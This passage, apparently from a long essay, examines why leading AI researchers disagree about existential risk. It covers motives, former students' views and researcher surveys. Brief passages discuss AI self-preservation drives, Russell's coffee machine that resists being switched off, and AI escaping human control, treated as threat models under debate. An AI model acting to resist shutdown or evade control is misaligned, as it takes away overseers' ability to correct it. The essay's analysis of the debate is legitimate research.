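LeCun told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises a Financial Times interview in which he later explained why. Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old founder, to run its most advanced AI work, which technically made him LeCun's boss. LeCun called him inexperienced in research.

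They also disagreed about LLMs. LeCun said Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and that many people there would have liked him to stop saying publicly that LLMs were a dead end for reaching superintelligence. He refused, saying his integrity as a scientist wouldn't allow it. Staying at Meta had become "politically difficult".

LeCun publicly contradicted Meta about the technology it was spending billions on, which makes it less likely that his views on extinction were simply loyalty to his employer. But it doesn't prove that those views were independent, because they suited the company, which was giving away its models and stood to lose if governments restricted open weights. In 2023 he posted that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk", as VentureBeat reported.

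LeCun's departure from Meta is a better test, and it didn't change his mind. He called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor reported, and nine months after leaving he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all". If Meta's money had been the reason he wasn't worried, you might expect him to have become a little more concerned after he left.

This test has two problems. LeCun wrote his 2016 post about AI takeover more than two years after he joined Facebook, so it can't show what he thought before the company paid him. People also tend to keep an opinion they have defended in public for ten years, even if their original reason for it has gone.

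The third problem is that LeCun still had a commercial interest in AI after he left Meta. He now has his own company, AMI Labs, to protect, and Meta planned to work with it. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts AMI's value at $3.5 billion before the $1.03 billion it raised, or $4.53 billion afterwards. Each 1% of AMI was therefore worth about $45 million on paper, roughly what Google paid for all of Hinton's company. AMI's investors include Nvidia, which sells the chips that LLM developers use.

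AMI's interests are mixed, though. According to Singapore EDB, LeCun says AMI's systems will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than LLMs, which is a better sales pitch if customers fear LLMs. A cynical founder in his position might therefore agree with Hinton that today's AI could kill everyone. But fear of AI in general would hurt AMI too, since it also wants to build machines that plan their own actions. Strict rules would also hurt it. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for regulation in July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that startups would find a complex certification process much harder than those companies would.

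The most profitable message for AMI would probably be that LLMs are unreliable and that AI is no threat to humanity. LeCun was saying more or less this for years before AMI existed, so he may well have started the company because of his opinions rather than adopted them to help it.

LeCun's new job does make it harder to take his criticism of competitors at face value. In May he told people not to listen to AI chief executives, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Capacity, *'Don't listen to CEOs'*, 2026). The following month he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI labs raised their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted that LeCun was also selling the alternative. He decided he was "too disorganized" and too old to be AMI's chief executive, but as its executive chairman he has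 a vested interest too.

### Bengio on wanting to be good

Bengio thinks psychology helps explain why researchers disagree. He wrote his August 2023 post partly to correct a BBC headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying. He had said that the subject was emotionally hard for people who, like him, had built their identity around doing something useful for humanity.

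In the post, Bengio asks how rational colleagues with similar values can disagree so strongly. Part of his answer is that people want to think of themselves as good and their work as worthwhile. If AI might be catastrophic, a researcher has to question both, and finding a reassuring argument is much more comfortable. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

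He uses himself as an example. Before 2023 he accepted the usual reassuring arguments, such as that human-level AI would probably be so different from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He admits to "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. He writes less about loyalty to a group, but it could easily add to the problem, because saying that a technology might kill everyone sounds like an accusation when all your friends are building it.

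He also writes that he often thought about his grandson, who was then 20 months old. He felt unable to ignore what might happen to the boy and to everyone else, though on some days he wished he could.

Attachment to his work is a believable explanation for why Bengio took so long to worry, but it doesn't explain why LeCun still doesn't. Hinton and Bengio had invested as much of their lives in neural networks as LeCun had, and they changed their minds within months, though attachment to that work may have delayed them. If attachment is what keeps LeCun from worrying, something else must make his attachment stronger or his doubts weaker.

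### Could regret and attention make someone too worried?

Critics can use the same kind of reasoning against Bengio. If AI is about to end the world, its inventors are among the most important people in history. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist and former postdoc of Bengio's, complained in 2023 that the warnings were reviving the idea of the hero scientist. He noted that the open letters always put Hinton's and Bengio's names at the top.

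Regret could have a similar effect, since a scientist who feels guilty may find it a relief to warn people. Changing your mind in public also makes it embarrassing to change it back. Changing back would now be especially awkward for Bengio, because LawZero's researchers and up to C$300 million in promised government money depend on the danger being real.

Some of this may be true, but it doesn't explain why Bengio became worried, because he changed his mind about two years before LawZero existed. He and Hinton were already famous and had won computing's highest prize, so they had less to gain from attention than almost anyone in their field. LeCun, who shared the prize, gets attention too, since journalists are keen to hear from the one winner of the three who isn't worried.

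It is also unclear how love for a child would affect someone's judgment of the risk. A grandfather might exaggerate a danger to his grandson, or refuse to believe in it because the idea is too painful. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said he still hadn't come to terms emotionally with what superintelligence could do to his children's future. He said he was 77 and would be "out of here soon", but he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children and younger relatives.

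Bengio mostly anticipates these objections. He writes that his own thinking is probably still biased, and he criticises both people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the risk as science fiction.

### Lobbyists and believers

LeCun makes his harshest accusations against the heads of AI companies. In an October 2023 post reproduced by DailyAI, he accused Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" aimed at regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He was milder about Hinton and Bengio, questioning their judgement but not their honesty when he said they were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

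Hassabis denied that Google DeepMind wanted regulatory capture. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that he listed three risks: immediate harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control. He wanted to discuss regulation well before anything dangerous was imminent. These are good reasons for regulation, but a company that wanted to shut out competitors could give the same ones, and an executive who sincerely believes in a danger can still profit from the rules against it.

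Amodei's case is stranger because he warns about AI while building it. According to The Decoder, LeCun called him "a doomer" who keeps working on human-level AI anyway, and concluded that he must be dishonest, corrupt or convinced that only he is enlightened enough to have it. LeCun left out Anthropic's own reason, that it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. This belief is convenient for Anthropic and could be mistaken, but someone could hold it honestly.

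By 2026 LeCun also attributed the warnings to effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good people can expect to do by working on them. Preventing extinction ranks high because so many lives are at stake, even if each project has only a small chance of helping. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", that the movement was "super toxic", and that its followers inside AI labs suffered from "paranoia". He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder aligned with the movement. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

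Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, calling the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies were using to promote their products.

Some executives who warn about AI may be lobbying for advantage without believing the warning, and others may be paranoid and believe it too strongly. There is more evidence that the fear is sincere. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at several AI labs had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Their distress shows that they believe the danger is real, though they could still be wrong.

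Neither accusation fits Hinton or Bengio well. Hinton had left Google before he began campaigning. Bengio has a financial link to effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy was an early donor to his nonprofit, LawZero, but he had been warning about extinction for two years by then.

### How much a motive can tell you

A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight. It isn't a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI models, 100 of them dangerous, and asks its own scientist about each one. The scientist wants to please the company, so he calls 99% of the safe models safe, but also 90% of the dangerous ones:

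| | Called safe | Called dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **900 safe models** | 891 | 9 |
| **100 dangerous models** | 90 | 10 |
| **Share that are dangerous** | **9%** | **53%** |

Before asking him, you would have put the chance that any given model was dangerous at 10%. If he calls it safe, the chance falls only to 9%, so his reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger either. His warnings are much stronger evidence, because he gives them against his own interest. A safety group that raised money by frightening people would have the opposite incentive, so its reassurances would be stronger evidence than its warnings.

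To apply this method to the real dispute, you have to know which opinion serves the speaker's interest, and people disagree about that. Amodei's warnings go against his interest if they scare away customers, but not if they lead to rules that keep out competitors. Bengio is growing more optimistic about an approach that LawZero is developing, so his optimism isn't clearly against his interest, even though he campaigns for AI safety.

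You can also judge the arguments without considering who makes them. Russell's argument that a coffee machine has a reason to stop people switching it off doesn't depend on whether he enjoys giving lectures, and LeCun's point that designers can add penalties for harming people would be just as good if Meta had paid him to make it.

When someone speaks against his own interest, it may show only that he is sincere. LeCun had little to gain at Meta by saying that LLMs "certainly can't plan", and he clearly meant it, but he turned out to be wrong.

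## Do their students and the wider field divide along the same lines?

The four men's former students don't divide the way their teachers do. Several people who trained with LeCun or Schmidhuber have signed warnings about AI, while some who worked with Hinton or Bengio think talk of extinction is a distraction. In surveys, the wider field falls between the two camps. In the best-known one, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, lower than Hinton's estimate but far above LeCun's.

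### What could a lab pass on?

If students tended to adopt their supervisor's view of existential risk, most of Hinton's and Bengio's former students would be worried about it, and most of LeCun's and Schmidhuber's would not.

Hinton and Bengio became alarmed only in 2023, long after most of their best-known students had left, which makes it harder to argue that those students got their views on risk from them. Someone who finished a doctorate with Hinton in 2013, for example, had a teacher who thought superhuman AI was many decades away. Students might still have learned a way of thinking that later made both them and their teacher worry, so it is worth comparing their views.

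### Hinton's and Bengio's former colleagues

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who won the 2012 image recognition contest with Hinton, later became OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2023 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The passage appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI takeover.

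Sutskever agrees with Hinton about the risk but probably didn't get the idea from him. In footage shot between 2016 and 2019, when Hinton still thought there was plenty of time, Sutskever compared the way AI might treat people with the way people treat animals when they want to build a road. The Guardian released the footage in a short documentary in 2023.

Aidan Gomez worked with Hinton at Google in Toronto before co-founding Cohere, which sells LLMs to businesses. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that existential risk deserved study, but that doomsday talk was distracting politicians from nearer dangers such as misinformation. LeCun, once Hinton's postdoc, is a more obvious exception.

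Bengio's lab is just as divided. Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks as Bengio's doctoral student, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. So did David Krueger, who studied at Mila and had co-written a long research agenda on existential risk from AI in 2020, three years before Bengio changed his mind. Kyunghyun Cho, Bengio's former postdoc, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that he was disappointed by the discussion of extinction, which he thought was drawing attention away from AI's actual benefits and harms.

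### LeCun's and Schmidhuber's former students

The best evidence about these two labs is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of the leading AI companies. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development.

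Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed. LeCun was one of his doctoral supervisors at New York University. Piotr Mirowski, another of LeCun's doctoral students there, also signed. So did Tom Schaul, who did his doctorate with Schmidhuber in Lugano and then worked as a postdoc with LeCun, so he trained with both of the men who are calm about existential risk. All three names are in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July. Sutskever's name was on the list by early August, according to Willison (2026).

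A signature on this statement is weaker evidence that someone fears AI than a signature on the extinction statement. Some signatories are frightened. One, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without international controls "insane and suicidal". Others only want a slowdown to be possible. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, wrote that he didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. But LeCun has argued against slowing down, so even these signatories are closer to Hinton and Bengio than to him.

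Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter at Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano. In 2011 he answered questions from the same LessWrong interviewer as Schmidhuber. Asked about the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within a year of reaching roughly human level, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would do so "pretty efficiently". He signed the extinction statement in 2023.

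Legg's supervisor, Hutter, may matter more than the institute. Hutter later moved to Australia, where he supervised Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, and Tom Everitt, now at Google. Both signed the July statement, and in 2023 Leike put his p(doom) between 10% and 90%. Hutter is known for a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises its reward, and studying such an agent might well make someone worry about what it would do for that reward. But this is an after-the-fact explanation, and many of Hutter's other students may have no such worry.

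| | Connection | Statement | Worried? | Like the lab's leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ilya Sutskever** | Hinton's doctoral student | Superintelligence could cause extinction (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| **Aidan Gomez** | Worked with Hinton at Google | Doomsday talk is a distraction (2023) | No | No |
| **Ian Goodfellow** | Bengio's doctoral student | Signed the extinction statement (2023) | Yes | Yes |
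| **David Krueger** | Studied at Mila | Signed the extinction statement (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| **Kyunghyun Cho** | Bengio's postdoc | Disappointed by talk of extinction (2023) | No | No |
| **Wojciech Zaremba** | LeCun's doctoral student | Signed the July statement (2026) | Yes | No |
| **Piotr Mirowski** | LeCun's doctoral student | Signed the July statement (2026) | Yes | No |
| **Tom Schaul** | Schmidhuber's doctoral student, then LeCun's postdoc | Signed the July statement (2026) | Yes | No |
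| **Shane Legg** | Doctorate at Schmidhuber's institute | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" (2011) | Yes | No |

Three of the five people from Hinton's and Bengio's side are worried about existential risk, as are all four from LeCun's and Schmidhuber's side. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they divided along the same lines as the four researchers.

### Who gets into the table

The table doesn't show that LeCun's lab produces more worried people than Hinton's. Zaremba, Mirowski and Schaul are in it because they signed a statement, and a list of signatures leaves out people who read the statement and weren't worried by it.

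The effect can be large. Suppose a lab has 100 former members, of whom 20 are worried and 80 are calm. If half of the worried ones sign a public statement and one in 20 of the calm ones tells a journalist that the fear is overblown, outsiders will hear from ten worried people and four calm ones. It would then seem that 71% of the former members are worried, when the true figure is 20%.

Founders are overrepresented too. Sutskever, Zaremba, Legg and Gomez all co-founded AI companies, so journalists ask for their opinions and their companies have an interest in the answers. They have also had years to pick up ideas from colleagues. Zaremba had been at OpenAI for more than ten years when he signed, much longer than he spent with LeCun. Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy, 533 worked at Anthropic and 62 at Meta, a far larger company.

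So these nine people can't show what share of each lab is worried, but they do show that a lab doesn't fix its members' views. Even if Legg counts as Hutter's student rather than Schmidhuber's, three of the four labs have at least one clear exception, and Schaul is an exception for the fourth.

### Bengio's letter to the people he trained

On 8 October 2026 Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked those who truly put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, which suggests that not all of his students share his view of the danger.

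Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and admits that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must build self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it must do so before its rivals. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

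He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon said his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and concentrated on trying to make their own work safe, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. Before he resigned, Coxon had signed the July statement asking for a slowdown.

The letter leaves out the strongest objection to resigning, that the careful people will be the ones who leave. OpenAI's staff underestimated the early signs of the July attack, and having fewer worried people there would hardly have helped. Resignations may also slow a company less than they used to. When Alex Cloud of Anthropic signed the July statement, he wrote that he no longer writes code and instead instructs Claude, which runs his experiments. If AI does more of the work, the company can manage with fewer researchers, but it still needs people who will object.

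Bengio could reply that these people have been objecting for years while the race has only sped up, and that they could do something useful elsewhere. The letter is partly an attempt to recruit them, and a fairly honest one. He says LawZero and similar groups lack "time, and people like you", and that LawZero has a plan to raise billions more.

It also contains the sentence "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." He can't mean this literally, because his guardrail lets an agent act whenever the estimated risk is below a limit, and a useful limit has to be above zero. None of his former students is known to have publicly answered the letter.

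### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys avoid some of the problems of relying on famous researchers. For the best-known one, conducted in autumn 2023 and published the following January, Katja Grace and her colleagues got responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

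The median answer was 5%, the figure Bengio cites, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. For example, five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce that median and mean. LeCun would be near the low end of that range and Hinton near 20%, so many respondents would hold views close to each of theirs.

The wording made a difference. Another random group gave a median of 10% when asked how likely people were to lose control of advanced AI and die out or lose their power as a result. But that is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes a related objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity.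 In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

Survey results also depend on who answers. About 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took part. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, a self-selected audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, with a median in the 40% to 60% range.

Even so, Hinton and Bengio probably didn't create the field's worry. In an earlier round of Grace's survey, in the summer of 2022, 48% of 738 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and neither man had begun to campaign.

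Researchers' forecasts about AI progress deserve some suspicion too. In 2023 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). When Grace's team asked when every job could be fully automated, the median was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In a 2025 survey of a different panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. That counts against experts who expected slow progress, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines will be dangerous.

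O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that "a few powerful voices" were dominating the public debate, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported early results from 4,260 people who answered in summer 2024, of whom 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought there were more risks. These results look much calmer than those of Grace's survey but don't contradict them, because someone can think AI will probably do more good than harm and still give it a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

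### Why ordinary experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, to ask about the reasons behind their views, and 111 answered. They rated statements from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Field defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

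| Statement | Agreed | Average: academics | Average: industry | Average: safety researchers | Standard deviation, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks** | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 | 1.13 |
| **Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs** | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 | 1.03 |
| **Catastrophic risks are generally overstated** | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 | 1.19 |
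| **We can always turn off AIs that behave badly** | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| **Existing methods can produce AGI** | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.18 |

On a five-point scale, standard deviations this large mean that many people agreed with each statement and many disagreed. Since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the third, at least a fifth must have thought both that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that other people worry too much. These views are treated as opposites in the public argument.

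The respondents don't divide the way the four men do either. Few thought existing methods could produce AGI, which puts most of the field nearer to LeCun. But about half expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, as Hinton does, and only about a third thought we could always switch off a badly behaved AI.

Field sorts his respondents into two outlooks. In one, AI is a tool that people can control and turn off, and its dangers are overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that may develop its own drives and escape control. LeCun mostly fits the first, and Hinton and Bengio fit the second. Schmidhuber fits neither, because he expects AIs to have their own goals and welcomes this. Field's evidence for two separate groups is also weaker than it sounds, because he counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only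 about 6% of the variation in the other.

Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee machine, or knew only the term. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that safety researchers should explain themselves better, and they probably should. But the lack of worry could also cause the lack of knowledge, since people who think a danger is silly don't read about it. Ignorance can't explain LeCun's lack of worry, since he debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

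The figures for safety researchers need particular caution. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. Field also found most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

The newest survey is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. LeCun is in the minority on that question. The result doesn't show that half of them fear extinction, because a researcher might want a slower pace to protect jobs or to stop agents from hacking companies.

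*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, treats the disagreement itself as a warning. It argues that experts in a mature field wouldn't differ so much about how a machine behaves, and that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a catastrophe. The comparison is a little unfair, since a bomb is meant to destroy things and AI isn't, but it is a good answer to anyone who finds the lack of agreement reassuring.

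### Michael Jordan's objection

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught for many years at Berkeley, is more dismissive than LeCun, who at least expects machines to match people one day. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published in the French newspaper Libération on 4 October (Cerf, 2026), Jordan called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and said that such talk does real harm when it dominates public debate.

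Jordan thinks Hinton is arguing that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce it in silicon, and that copies that pool what they learn will grow into a superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he says. But the first step isn't Hinton's, since he never found the brain's learning method. Developers also already train networks by pooling what copies learn. Jordan's objection would be stronger if he attacked only the last step, because sharing knowledge quickly doesn't guarantee superintelligence.

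Jordan agrees with LeCun about the July attack. He blames bad engineering and says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI. But chemical companies also work under safety laws, and Jordan dismisses calls to regulate AI as "theater" by companies that want to control their own regulation.

Jordan describes the worried young employees of AI companies as naive, and says many of them come from the humanities and don't do engineering. This doesn't fit the July statement very well, because the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, as did Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models. Jordan is kinder about Bengio, whom he calls "a little different" because he works directly on safety.

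Jordan supervised Bengio's postdoctoral work at MIT in the early 1990s and later Andrew Ng's doctorate, but only Ng came to share his scepticism about extinction. Ng has accused big technology companies of lying about AI's risks.
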